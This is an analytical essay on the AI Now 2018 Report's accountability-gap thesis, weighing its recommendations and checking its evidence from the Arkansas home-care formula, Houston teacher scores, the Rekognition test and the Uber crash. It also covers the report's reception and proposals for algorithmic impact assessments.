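# The accountability gap thesis of the AI Now 2018 Report

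## What the report argued and recommended in December 2018

The AI Now Institute is a research organization in New York that studies the social effects of artificial intelligence. It published its third annual report in December 2018, when it was still part of New York University (NYU). *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) argued that the distance between the people who build and profit from AI and the people it was likely to hurt was growing, and that existing rules could not make anyone answer for the harm. The report called this the accountability gap. Accountability here means having to answer for a system's effects to someone who can demand an explanation and impose a remedy or penalty. The report dealt mainly with the United States and used "AI" broadly, to cover systems from old rule-based programs to neural networks. The broad definition matters because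 much of the report's evidence concerns automated decision systems, meaning software that makes or supports decisions about people, such as benefit hours or bail, and that software need not use machine learning.

### The institute and the events of 2018

The AI Now Institute grew out of a symposium that NYU held with the Obama White House in July 2016. Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, the founder of Google's Open Research group, chaired it. Crawford said the structural questions were who would benefit most from AI, who would decide how it works and who would face the risks, according to NYU Law's *NYU's Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016). These questions already contained most of the 2018 thesis. The symposium report also said that only a handful of large actors could afford to build AI, according to Boing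 Boing's summary (2016). A year later, *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017) called on public agencies in fields such as criminal justice and welfare to stop using "black box" systems, whose workings outsiders cannot examine. It also called for strong oversight behind any code of ethics.

Crawford and Whittaker kept their posts at Microsoft and Google when they launched the institute in November 2017, according to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*. The 2018 report's title page lists those affiliations beside the institute's name. Microsoft, Google and Google's AI lab DeepMind also partly funded the institute, according to The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019). The report still names Microsoft and Google and covers their military and immigration contracts. The AI Now Institute has been independent since mid-2022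 and now takes no corporate money.

Whittaker and her co-authors were writing at the end of a bad year for the industry. In March 2018 the press revealed that the political firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of about 50 million Facebook users, and that Google was building AI for Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone surveillance program. A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona the same month. Employees at Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce asked their companies to drop contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and in November 20,000 Google workers walked out over harassment, unequal pay and unaccountable management. Companies had answered the criticism with ethical principles and software for detecting bias. Whittaker and her colleagues thought neither let the public check whether companies had fixed the problems.

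### The thesis and its three gaps

The thesis combines two claims. The first is that the gap between those who develop and profit from AI and those most likely to suffer from it "is growing larger, not smaller". The second is that "the frameworks presently governing AI are not capable of ensuring accountability". Showing that the gap is growing requires a comparison between two dates, but the AI Now 2018 Report relies on the scandals of a single year. The second claim requires only examples of serious harms for which nobody had to answer.

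Whittaker and colleagues use "gap" for three different things without distinguishing them. Often they mean an unequal split, in which companies take the profit and the harm falls on other people, who are frequently poor or already subject to discrimination. Elsewhere they mean that basic safeguards are missing, and they name responsibility, liability and due process. Someone who loses home care because of a program's output may find no official who can explain the decision and no workable way to appeal it. In discussing the Uber death, they also write of a "regulatory accountability gap", meaning a hole in the law. Liability rules treat humans and machines differently, so a crash that involves both an automated car and an inattentive backup driver fits no category neatly. Arizona had opened its roads to driverless cars without settling who would be liable.

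The three gaps can occur separately. Arizona could pass a statute making the operator liable for every crash, and the operator would still keep the profits while pedestrians bore the physical risk. A public agency could write its own benefits software, with no company profiting, and still leave people no way to contest an error. So evidence for one gap is not necessarily evidence for the others. Rising inequality between AI companies and everyone else, for instance, would not show that courts had become worse at giving redress.

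### Seven causes

In its executive summary, the AI Now 2018 Report lists five causes of the accountability gap: little government regulation, a concentrated industry, weak governance inside companies, unequal power between companies and the people they serve, and a cultural divide between engineers and the populations their systems affect. The introduction adds secrecy and the incentives for speed. The list comes with little explanation, so readers have to look for the reasoning in the rest of the report.

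The lack of regulation is the easiest part of the argument to follow. A company cannot breach a rule that does not exist, and nobody can compel it to explain itself if no agency has jurisdiction. In December 2018, no federal law set standards or limits for facial recognition. A 2008 Illinois law on biometric data came close, though it does not mention the technology.

Weak company governance removes the other chance to stop a project. Google published AI principles that year, but the public could not tell who would oversee them. Employees organized against Dragonfly, the company's planned censored search engine for China, after media reports had exposed it, and internal checks do little if staff learn of a project from the press.

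Whittaker and colleagues observe that unequal power makes it harder to complain, because the people most exposed to harm commonly lack the money and access to bring an appeal. A single system's errors may also show up only as a pattern across many cases, which no individual claimant sees.

Trade secrecy law lets a vendor withhold how its system works, and it can cover the training data, the code and the business decisions behind a product. Without this evidence, a claimant cannot show what went wrong, and the agency that bought the software may be unable to explain its own decision.

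A subtler effect of the incentives for speed is that nobody has to think about risk at the design stage. Researchers gain by publishing first, and companies gain by launching early and revising later. Developers and sales staff assume that the policy and legal departments will deal with any social consequences. The omission becomes apparent when somebody eventually asks who accepted the risk.

The remaining two causes are less convincing as explanations of why no one answers for harm. As evidence of the cultural divide, the AI Now 2018 Report cites an estimate that women made up 12% of contributors to three leading machine learning conferences in 2017. This divide mostly explains why harm happens, because engineers may not recognize an injury they have never been exposed to. It affects accountability when engineers also decide what counts as a valid complaint. If fairness means passing a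 mathematical test, a company can pass the test and consider the matter closed. The report also says that very few companies can create AI at scale and that their reach is global, but it hardly explains how this concentration lets a company escape responsibility. Concentration could do so in two ways. A customer with few alternatives cannot punish a vendor by leaving, and a government that wants jobs from one of these companies may offer lax rules. The report hints at the second when it suggests that the promise of technology jobs swayed Arizona.

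### The ten recommendations

The AI Now Institute (2018) published all ten recommendations in full in its launch post, under a headline that highlighted better regulation, protection for workers and truth in advertising. The AI Now 2018 Report does not match the recommendations to causes of the accountability gap, but most of them fit one.

Recommendations 1, 2 and 6 respond to the lack of regulation. Recommendation 1 asks governments to expand the powers of existing agencies to oversee, audit and monitor AI, each in its own field. (An audit is a check of a system against a stated standard, by its developer or by outsiders.) Recommendation 2 asks for national laws on facial recognition and on affect recognition, which is software that claims to read emotion, character or intent from faces or voices. These laws would require more than public notice and would let communities reject the technology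 in both public and private settings. The AI Now 2018 Report goes beyond this recommendation in its body text, which says that policymakers should not fund or further the deployment of these systems in public spaces. Recommendation 6 asks consumer protection agencies to apply truth-in-advertising law to AI vendors. This could also slow the release of AI products, since a company that must support its claims has some reason to test before it sells.

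Two recommendations address governance inside companies. Recommendation 3 proposes board seats for rank-and-file employees, external ethics boards, independent monitoring, and permission for outside experts to audit key systems and publish what they find. Recommendation 5 would have companies protect conscientious objectors, labor organizers and whistleblowers, and let workers know what they are working on. The reason was that whistleblowers had told journalists about the secret projects that year, and public protests had followed.

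The AI Now 2018 Report recommends that vendors who sell to government waive trade secrecy and any other legal claim that prevents a full audit, and that agencies demand this waiver before they sign a contract. This is Recommendation 4, the most exact of the ten. Recommendation 8 is much less specific. It calls for an account of the "full stack supply chain", from the origins of training data to energy use and the low-paid workers who label data and moderate content, but it does not say who must produce the account or who would receive it.

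Recommendation 9 would address unequal power through more funding for litigation, labor organizing and community participation. Recommendations 7 and 10 concern the cultural divide. Under Recommendation 7, companies would look beyond the "pipeline" of diverse recruits and deal with the exclusion, harassment and unequal pay that people face once hired. Under Recommendation 10, university AI programs would bring in the social sciences and humanities.

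None of the ten recommendations directly addresses industry concentration. None proposes breaking up companies, blocking mergers or opening access to computing power, although the report names concentration as a cause of the accountability gap and returns to it in the conclusion. Any connection between this omission and the founders' employers would be speculation. The institute's emphasis later changed. In 2023 Sarah Myers West, a co-author of the 2018 report and by then the institute's managing director, told Business Insider, in a remark the institute reproduces on its site, that meaningful reform had to start with the concentration of power.

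The ten recommendations also omit algorithmic impact assessments, which are reviews of an automated system's likely effects made before anyone buys or uses it. The omission is odd because the institute had its own framework for these assessments, and Whittaker and colleagues endorse it in the body of the report. Pre-release trials, which Campolo and colleagues had asked companies to run in 2017, are missing too, so no recommendation specifically addresses the incentives for speed.

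### Why sector regulators

Whittaker and colleagues prefer sector-specific regulation, in which each field's existing regulator makes and enforces the rules for AI, to a national AI safety body or a general certification scheme. They argue that health, education, criminal justice and welfare each have their own history, law and hazards. A wrong score does different damage in a hospital than in a bail hearing, and a central body would struggle to know enough about every field to write nuanced rules. They want regulators to prioritize the application over the technology, and their models are the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. They also question an ethics certificate that the engineers' association IEEE was planning, because they doubt that one standard could be reliable across all contexts and all AI systems.

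The argument is sensible, but the AI Now 2018 Report's own examples give reasons for caution. The Uber death, its clearest case of a gap in the law, happened on the roads, where one of the two agencies it offers as models already operates. The report does, however, call for such agencies to have larger powers. It also cites concerns that the Food and Drug Administration cleared a new Apple Watch too quickly in order to keep up with the industry. In that case the agency had the expertise, and the concern was about its willingness to resist pressure to move quickly.

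Facial recognition is harder to regulate by sector. Police, shops and schools all use it, so no single regulator is responsible for it, and Recommendation 2 therefore calls for laws specific to the technology. The AI Now 2018 Report does not discuss how this fits with Recommendation 1. It seems to allow an exception for tools that are used in many fields and that it considers dangerous in most of them. It does not specify how many other tools would qualify.

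### Why ethics codes are not enough

Whittaker and colleagues credit ethics codes with providing a shared vocabulary, making developers aware of risks and setting a standard by which others can later judge a company's conduct. But the codes lack any means of enforcement. An outsider can compare a decision with the published principle after the fact, but cannot see how the company reached the decision and has no power to reverse it. The report quotes Lucy Suchman, a scholar of human-computer interaction, who called vague principles "vacuous" without bodies for deliberation, appeal and redress. The AI Now Institute's founders had made the same point at their October symposium, in a talk excerpted in the institute's *Ethics, Organizing, and Accountability*: "Accountability rarely works without liability at the back end."

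The AI Now 2018 Report also cites a study in which telling engineers to consider a professional code of ethics had no observed effect on their decisions. It argues that markets may penalize good conduct, since shares in Facebook and Twitter dropped for a time after the companies announced more spending on security and efforts against misinformation. It adds that ethics codes tend to treat the technology as inevitable, so they address how to build a system well but seldom whether to build it.

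All of this supports the claim that ethics codes are insufficient. The report also raises the stronger possibility that they forestall binding law, citing Ben Wagner of the Vienna University of Economics and Business, who saw ethics as the "easy" option for those unable or unwilling to regulate. Others made this argument more forcefully in 2019. In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger described an "ethics washing" industry that exists to delay regulation. The Intercept described the corporate promotion of "ethical AI" as a lobbying strategy and included AI Now in its list of institutes with industry money.

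The claim that ethics codes displaced a law needs more evidence than the claim that codes without penalties fail to hold anyone to account, which is true almost by definition. The stronger claim requires an example of a law that the codes stopped or weakened. Whittaker and colleagues do not name one, and they mention that Microsoft's president had himself called for regulation of facial recognition. The Intercept counters that Microsoft lobbied, most notably in Washington state, for a mild law with tests for bias while several cities were passing bans. This is good evidence that the company tried to shape the law, but weaker evidence that its ethical principles affected the outcome.

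The objection to ethics codes also applies to four of the ten recommendations (3, 4, 5 and 7), which ask companies to act voluntarily. A board seat or an independent audit has more force than a list of principles because it gives other people some power over the company, but the company must first agree to this. An agency can press a company to waive trade secrecy by refusing to buy its product. The only pressure for a board seat came from employees. The organizers of the Google walkout had demanded an employee representative on the board, but a week later the company agreed to end forced arbitration in sexual harassment cases and conceded little else.

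## The evidence the report cited, and how well it holds up

The AI Now 2018 Report supports its accountability gap thesis with cases, mostly from journalism, lawsuits and advocacy groups. The main cases describe real events, but several details are wrong, and some of the errors affect what the cases can support.

### Home care in Arkansas

The AI Now 2018 Report cites the case of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and received 56 hours of home care a week through an Arkansas Medicaid program. In 2016 an assessor typed her answers into a computer and told her she would get 32. The report adds that hundreds of other disabled people lost hours, and that the nonprofit law firm Legal Aid of Arkansas won a ruling that the new program was "erroneous and unconstitutional". The facts about Dobbs are right, but no court ruled in those terms.

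For about 17 years, state nurses had set the hours by professional judgment. *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (Chief Justice Kemp, 2017) describes the formula that replaced this system. It used the answers to a 286-question assessment to place each person in one of 23 tiers, each with a set number of hours between 6 and 81 a week, and nurses could not move anyone to a different tier. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018), the article on which Whittaker and her co-authors relied, reports that only about 60 of the items affected the result. For some people, scoring a three instead of a four on one item meant losing dozens of hours a month. InterRAI, a nonprofit coalition of health researchers, designed the formula, but the state decided how many hours to assign to each tier. A state with more money to spend could have used the same formula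 and cut hours for far fewer people.

"Erroneous" is a fair description of the software. During a federal trial in October 2016, InterRAI's president, Brant Fries, worked through the scores of one plaintiff, Ethel Jacobs, and the state then admitted that it had used the wrong calculation. Its vendor had installed a version that ignored diabetes. The vendor had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people, most of whom were given too few hours. Fries denied that leaving out diabetes was an error, although he estimated that it hurt about 19% of beneficiaries.

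The word "unconstitutional" is mostly wrong. In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, the federal judge, Marshall (2016), dismissed the claim that the program lacked ascertainable standards. He ruled for Jacobs only on notice, because the state had not properly explained the cut to her. She had sued under both the Due Process Clause and the Medicaid Act, so her victory was partly constitutional, but it concerned the explanation and left the formula in place. In his 2017 fee order in the same case, Marshall called the claim she lost "the core of the case". A state judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the formula for everyone in May 2018. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, he did so because the agency had not told the public what it was changing when it adopted the rule. A letter in December 2015 had assured beneficiaries that only the program's name would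 change. Lecher had written only that the federal judge found the program "insufficiently implemented".

The distinction mattered in practice because an agency can cure bad notice by giving better notice. Dobbs got her hours back after the federal ruling, lost them again after the state rewrote its notices, and recovered them during an appeal. After Griffen's ruling, the agency won approval for an emergency rule within the week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Davis reported in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes* that Griffen held the agency in contempt. The agency later adopted a new rule, and the Supreme Court of Arkansas dismissed the appeal as moot in *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). Legal Aid's lawyer, Kevin De Liban, told The Markup (2020) that the assessment introduced in 2019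 removed about 30% of previously eligible people from the program.

The AI Now 2018 Report also omits the people whose hours increased. According to the plaintiffs' own brief, which Kemp quotes, the formula cut hours for 47% of beneficiaries and raised them for 43%, although the plaintiffs argued that the people with the most acute needs had lost the most. Arkansas defended the change by arguing that nurses' decisions had been open to favoritism. But the accountability gap depends on whether someone with a wrong result could get it corrected, not on whether the average person was worse off, and here the evidence is strong. By De Liban's count at one point, only nine of the 196 people who had appealed had won, and most of those nine were Legal Aid clients arguing on procedural grounds. A person with cerebral palsy could hardly have appealed over a coding mistake that the agency itself had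 not found.

### Teacher scores in Houston

From 2011 to 2015 the Houston school district rated teachers with a "value-added" model, which compares the growth in their students' test scores with the state average. The software company SAS produced the teachers' scores. The district used these scores to define which teachers were ineffective, and aimed to retain no more than 15% of those teachers. The teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers, according to Education Week (2017).

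Whittaker and colleagues write that no district employee could explain or replicate the results, and that a judge found that using them could violate due process. The opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) largely supports this account. The district admitted that it neither calculated the scores nor checked them. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher had. The district did not promptly correct mistakes, because correcting one teacher's score meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which could change everyone else's score.

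SAS withheld its source code and other information about its method from the district as well as the teachers. The AI Now 2018 Report is misleading when it says that the district had all the underlying data, because that makes the failure sound like incompetence.

Judge Stephen Smith was deciding whether to end the case without a trial. He let the teachers continue with their procedural due process claim because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. He rejected their three other claims: that the scores had no rational link to good teaching, that the system was too vague, and that it denied them equal protection. He wrote that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The teachers therefore had a right to check their scores, but not to be judged by a good measure of teaching. Jacobs's case had ended in much the same way. She was entitled to a better explanation, but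 the formula stayed in place. These two cases show a narrower gap than the one Whittaker and her co-authors describe. The courts were willing to enforce fair procedure, but they gave people little protection against a poor system that had been properly explained.

Smith thought the proper remedy was to overturn the district's policy and leave the trade secrets alone, so he did not order SAS to reveal anything. The report's recommendation that vendors waive trade secrecy would have given the teachers more than his ruling did. Still, his reasoning gives vendors a commercial motive to disclose their methods, since a public employer takes a legal risk if it fires people on the basis of a secret score.

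The parties settled in October 2017. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement effectively ended the use of value-added scores to terminate Houston teachers, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. Whittaker and her co-authors write that the district agreed to abandon the system. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016, but it told the court it was still considering the product, so the settlement mattered mainly because it kept the district from going back to it.

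### Child welfare in Los Angeles and Allegheny County

Whittaker and colleagues wrongly say that the same private vendor developed the child welfare systems in Los Angeles County and in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A university team led by Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein built the Allegheny tool for the county, and SAS built the predictive model that Los Angeles tried. Vaithianathan had also worked on the New Zealand model that the report discusses in its next paragraph, so perhaps the report should have linked Allegheny to New Zealand instead.

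In the Los Angeles example, the report also appears to conflate predictive analytics with Structured Decision Making, a scored questionnaire that caseworkers fill in. The county review that the report cites covered both.

The vendor error matters because it suggests that a company was selling a flawed, secret product from county to county. Allegheny County owned its tool and published documents about how it worked, so the tool is a poor example of vendor secrecy. The error does not affect the criticism the report takes from the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, that the tool drew too heavily on data about poor families and exposed them to more investigation.

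### The Rekognition test

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service, to compare photos of every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members. Whittaker and colleagues report "an error rate of nearly 40%" for non-white members and 5% for white members.

Those rates cannot be right. Congress has 535 members, and if both percentages were correct, 28 false matches would be possible only if about four members were non-white. The ACLU's post by Jacob Snow, which the report cites, gives nearly 40% as the share of the false matches that fell on people of color, who made up about 20% of Congress. That share is 11 of the 28. The actual error rates follow from these figures:

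| Group | Members (approx.) | False matches | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white | 107 | 11 | 10% |
| White | 428 | 17 | 4% |
| All | 535 | 28 | 5% |

The report's 5% figure for white members appears to be the rate for all of Congress. Non-white members were therefore about two and a half times as likely as white members to be wrongly matched, not eight times. The disparity is probably real, because if the errors were random, non-white members would account for 11 or more of the 28 only about 1.5% of the time. But 28 errors are too few to measure the disparity precisely. Whittaker (2019), in *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker*, told a House committee about the 28 false matches but gave neither percentage.

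Amazon's main objection was that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, which lets the software report fairly weak matches. The company said that police should use at least 95%, and later recommended 99%. In its own test, Amazon compared members of Congress with a collection of more than 850,000 faces and reported no false matches at 99%. The AI Now 2018 Report cites Amazon's response but quotes only its point about unrepresentative databases. The best answer to Amazon's objection is that police did not have to follow its advice. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of the two police customers that the report names, told Gizmodo in January 2019 that it did not use a confidence threshold.

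The test is better evidence of a risk than of an accountability gap. Nobody was arrested because of it, so there was no victim who might have sought a remedy and failed to get one. It also showed that outsiders could audit at least one commercial system without the vendor's cooperation.

### The Uber crash

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The AI Now 2018 Report points out that Uber had disabled the car's automatic braking, yet the backup driver was blamed. The report came out nearly two years before anyone was charged, and it turned out to be right about the blame.

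The National Transportation Safety Board reported in November 2019 that Uber had turned off Volvo's emergency braking while its own computer was driving, and had designed its software to avoid sudden braking because of the risk of false alarms. Uber relied on the operator to step in. The sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path, so the AI Now report's statement that the car failed to "see" her is not quite accurate. The board named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors.

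The board can investigate and recommend but cannot punish. In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Uber faced some consequences. Arizona's governor suspended its tests within days, and the company settled with members of Herzberg's family. Vasquez also bore a real share of the fault, because watching the road was her job. Even so, this case supports the thesis better than the others. Investigators explained in detail what had gone wrong, including the company's part in it, but the only criminal penalty went to an employee who had no control over the design.

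### The experiment on the ethics code

The claim that ethics codes have little effect on engineers comes from an experiment by Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill, published in 2018. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to make an ethical decision in each of 11 short scenarios. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing. These participants' answers did not differ detectably from those of a control group.

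Whittaker and colleagues describe this result accurately in the body of their report and call it preliminary. They go further in the executive summary, where they write that "studies show" ethical commitments have little measurable effect on software development practices unless companies tie them to structures of accountability. The experiment measured answers to hypothetical questions, so it could not show what engineers do at work. It also did not compare a code backed by penalties with one that had none, so it does not directly support the idea that enforcement would make the difference. That idea may well be true, but it needs support from other sources. The experiment also tested only a brief instruction to consider a general professional code, and a company could do more with its own principles, such as training staff in them or using them to review projects.

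### From the cases to the thesis

Whittaker and her co-authors chose cases in which something had gone wrong. They did not count the automated systems in use or the people those systems treated correctly, so readers cannot tell from the report how often such harm occurs or whether human officials do better. This does little to weaken the claim that existing rules fail to ensure accountability, which needs only examples. Choosing known failures could also leave out harm that nobody discovered. The Arkansas errors came to light because Jacobs's lawyer questioned the formula's designer in court, and people in other states may never have learned of similar mistakes in their files.

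Selection is a much greater problem for the claim that the gap is growing. The cases do not show a trend, and several began long before 2018. Houston adopted its scores in 2011, and Idaho introduced a flawed home care formula at about the same time. Lecher reports that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into a Colorado benefits system in the mid-2000s. This history could mean that the problem was old and had only become better known. The best reply is that governments were adopting more of these systems while the means of redress stayed much the same, so more people were exposed to the same weakness. This is plausible, but Whittaker and colleagues give no count to support their claim that adoption had increased substantially. A proper test would follow some measure of redress from year to year, such as the share of wrongful decisions that agencies corrected or how long the corrections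 took.

A skeptic could also say that much of this evidence is not about AI. The Arkansas formula fits on about 20 printed pages and works like a flowchart, and Houston's scores came from a statistical model. Both fit the report's broad definition of AI, but that does not establish that they are evidence about neural networks. A better reply is that officials could not explain even these comparatively simple systems. An agency that cannot find a mistake in a flowchart is unlikely to do better with a model that its own developers struggle to interpret. But if the trouble lies in how agencies buy, check and explain their tools, the remedy is better administrative law for every kind of formula, and a law limited to machine learning would have missed Arkansas. Agencies can also be secretive without a vendor. According to Lecher, Idaho built its formula in-house and then refused to disclose it,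 calling it a trade secret, so a waiver by vendors would not have helped the people whose funds the formula had cut.

The court victories are the hardest part of the evidence to interpret. They count against a strong version of the claim that existing law cannot hold anyone accountable, since judges used old rules on notice and due process to stop two systems and obtain explanations. Sometimes judges acted before the harm occurred. A temporary order kept Jacobs's hours from being cut while her case went on. Davis reported in *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* that she was 90 and died 11 days after the judge ruled for her. Most people in the program had no such order. Whittaker told Congress that the harm might have continued unchecked if Legal Aid had not sued and audited the system, and the record supports her. Protection depended on finding a lawyer willing to spend hundreds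 of hours on the case, and the court reimbursed only half the fees Legal Aid requested.

In 2019, under its new system, Arkansas removed one disabled person from the program and cut the care of two others by roughly 30%. All three appealed immediately and asked to keep their benefits during the appeal, as the Constitution allows, but the agency cut their benefits anyway. It had received at least 18 warnings about this practice, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023). In December 2022 a federal appeals court allowed the three to sue the officials personally. The settlement that followed paid $460,000, changed the appeal procedures for about 11,000 people and required the agency to report regularly to Legal Aid. This was full accountability, because the agency had to answer to outsiders and there was a financial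 penalty, but it came about four years after the three lost care. It also punished officials for ignoring appeals, an ordinary failure that could have happened without a computer.

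## Reception and first uses in policy and research

Press coverage of the AI Now 2018 Report was favorable, and each outlet focused on a different part of it. The Intercept's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Issue Urgent Warning Against Facial Scanning* concentrated on affect recognition and likened it to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from the face. Crawford cited Faception, which claimed to spot terrorists by their faces, and HireVue, which recorded job applicants and used their expressions to predict how well they would work. She asked how anyone could contest such a result. Whittaker said developers mostly disclaim responsibility and leave customers to decide what to do with the product.

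*Some Artificial Intelligence Should Be Regulated, Research Group Says* (Vanian, 2018), a Fortune article, led with the report's calls for oversight by existing agencies and for communities' right to reject facial recognition. Crawford compared this right to local governments' power to declare nuclear-free zones. She also sounded more hopeful than the report, because employees had made some companies change course and Microsoft and Amazon were not fighting regulation.

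Only Axios' *AI's accountability gap*, published in January 2019, took up the thesis itself. Axios described the gap mainly as a problem of missing rules and secrecy, and wrote little about who profits. Its examples complicate the thesis slightly, because they show that bad publicity or an internal check can lead to a correction. Several vendors corrected their facial recognition software after an MIT study showed that it often misidentified the gender of darker-skinned women, and Amazon dropped a recruiting tool after finding that it favored men. But neither publicity nor an internal check gives the people affected an explanation or a remedy. None of the three articles questioned the report's evidence.

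### The case for judging outcomes

The main rival view of the time appears in the Center for Data Innovation's *Competition and Consumer Protection in the 21st Century Hearings* (2019), a set of comments the think tank sent to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in February. It criticizes proposals much like AI Now's, so the two arguments can be compared. The comments were not a reply to AI Now, which they never mention, and their central idea comes from a paper the think tank published in May 2018, seven months before the AI Now 2018 Report.

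The Center for Data Innovation wants regulators to judge algorithms by what they do rather than by their inner workings. Regulators would hold the operator, the business or agency that uses the system, responsible because operators make the most important decisions about its effects. If the system caused harm, the regulator would ask whether the operator had intended the harm or been negligent. An operator could defend itself by showing that it had ways to confirm that the system worked as intended and to find and fix harmful results. Penalties would rise with intent and harm, so a harmless mistake would bring little or no punishment.

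The think tank gives several reasons for avoiding general rules on AI. Laws on credit and discrimination already apply whether a person or a program makes the decision. A duty to explain that covered only algorithms would hold them to a higher standard than biased people, and a company could escape it by handing the decision back to a person. Publishing source code would help competitors copy it, and even experts might not understand it. The most accurate models are often the hardest to explain. A bank that misjudges borrowers loses money, so it already has a reason to find its errors.

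AI Now and the Center for Data Innovation agree on more than their language suggests. Both reject a single AI regulator because harm in finance differs from harm in health care. The Center also accepts that market pressure is weak when a government agency uses an algorithm, because the agency does not bear the consequences of a bad decision. It would therefore support mandatory impact assessments for public agencies that make high-stakes decisions, such as those administering benefits. This would cover the Arkansas case and probably the Houston one, so the two organizations disagree little about the report's best evidence.

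The disagreement is mostly about vendors and private companies. An operator can check a system only if it has access to it. Houston's school district could not check its vendor's work, and Arkansas did not. The Center for Data Innovation expects operators who face penalties to demand better products. The Houston case gives this some support, but it required a lawsuit. The district gave up the scores when it had no contractor able to meet the court's standard.

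Judging outcomes also requires somebody to notice them. The think tank's own example is a job site whose advertising software favors one race by using zip codes. The public and even the site's owner might not see the harm, and the owner would have little financial reason to look. AI Now makes a similar argument for outside audits. The conflict between accuracy and explanation matters less than the comments suggest, at least in cases like Arkansas, where the formula was a flowchart and explaining it would not have made it less accurate.

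The objection about double standards is harder for AI Now to answer. If a rejected job applicant deserves an explanation, it is not obvious why it should matter whether the employer used software. One possible answer is that a flawed program can repeat its error across far more decisions than one person could make, a point the Center for Data Innovation accepts.

### Whittaker's testimony to Congress

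On June 26, 2019, Whittaker, who co-wrote the AI Now 2018 Report, presented its accountability gap thesis to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. She told the members that AI systems were slipping away from due process and other democratic protections, and that it was urgent to address "this accountability gap". Her written testimony cites the report.

She added new cases, including one in Brooklyn, where a landlord decided to install facial recognition at the entrance to rent-stabilized apartments. The tenants found out only because the landlord had to apply to a state agency, and their lawyer said the agency lacked the authority to protect them properly. In a building without rent stabilization, they might have learned of the system only after the landlord had signed the contract.

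Another of Whittaker's examples was the software that Immigration and Customs Enforcement used to recommend whether to detain or release immigrants. In 2017 the agency changed it so that it could only recommend detention. Whittaker said that the agency detained over 43,000 immigrants with no criminal history that year, more than three times as many as the year before. The software change cannot explain the whole increase, since enforcement policy also changed that year. But the software did what the agency wanted, so the case shows why she thought fixing errors was not enough.

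Whittaker made four requests:

1. Require algorithmic impact assessments before public bodies or companies acquire and use AI systems.
2. Require technology companies to waive trade secrecy and other legal claims that hinder oversight.
3. Require public disclosure, by name and vendor, of the technology involved in decisions about consumers.
4. Strengthen protections for whistleblowers and conscientious objectors in technology companies.

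Whittaker's requests on trade secrecy and whistleblowers came from the report's ten recommendations. The trade secrecy request was broader than the 2018 version, which covered only vendors who sell to government. Impact assessments, which were not among the ten, came first on the new list. Whittaker did not ask for stronger sector regulators or a national law on facial recognition, although Congress could have legislated for both.

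### Algorithmic impact assessments

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, April 2018) sets out AI Now's design for these assessments. The design follows the environmental impact assessment, in which an agency studies the likely damage from a project before approving it. Reisman and colleagues wrote for public agencies, and Whittaker extended the idea to companies in her testimony.

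The assessment process has five steps. It starts with a review before the agency acquires a system, while the agency can still reject it. The agency then discloses the system's purpose and how it might affect people. This step would have required Arkansas to publish its plan to replace nurses' judgment with a formula, instead of presenting it as a change of name. During the comment period that follows, disabled people and their lawyers could have worked through sample cases and shown who would lose hours. A due process challenge period would then have let them contest an inadequate assessment. Finally, the agency must renew the assessment, because systems and the conditions around them change.

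Renewal matters because the worst errors in Arkansas arose when the vendor turned the design into software. A review of the design alone would have missed them, so somebody had to test the installed version. StatsChat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018) quotes the authors' caution that assessments "will not solve all of the problems" that automated decision systems raise. An assessment of the immigration software, for example, would have exposed the change to the public, but an agency that wanted more detention could have published the assessment and gone ahead.

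Whittaker told Congress that Canada had adopted the framework. Her source was a web page from November 2018, before Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019. The directive requires federal departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before using an automated decision system. The assessment is a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring stricter duties, such as having a human make the final decision. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* describes the Canadian tool as a checklist-style version of the idea.

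The Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Democrats introduced in Congress in April 2019, would have required companies to do the assessments instead. It covered companies with more than $50 million in annual revenue or data on more than a million people, as well as data brokers. The three schemes differ most in what outsiders can do under them.

| | AI Now's framework | Canada's directive | Algorithmic Accountability Act |
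|---|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | Public agencies | Federal departments | Large companies and data brokers |
| Publication | Required | Required | Up to the company |
| Public comment period | Yes | No | No |
| Outside challenge to the assessment | Yes | No | No, but the FTC and state attorneys general could enforce the law |

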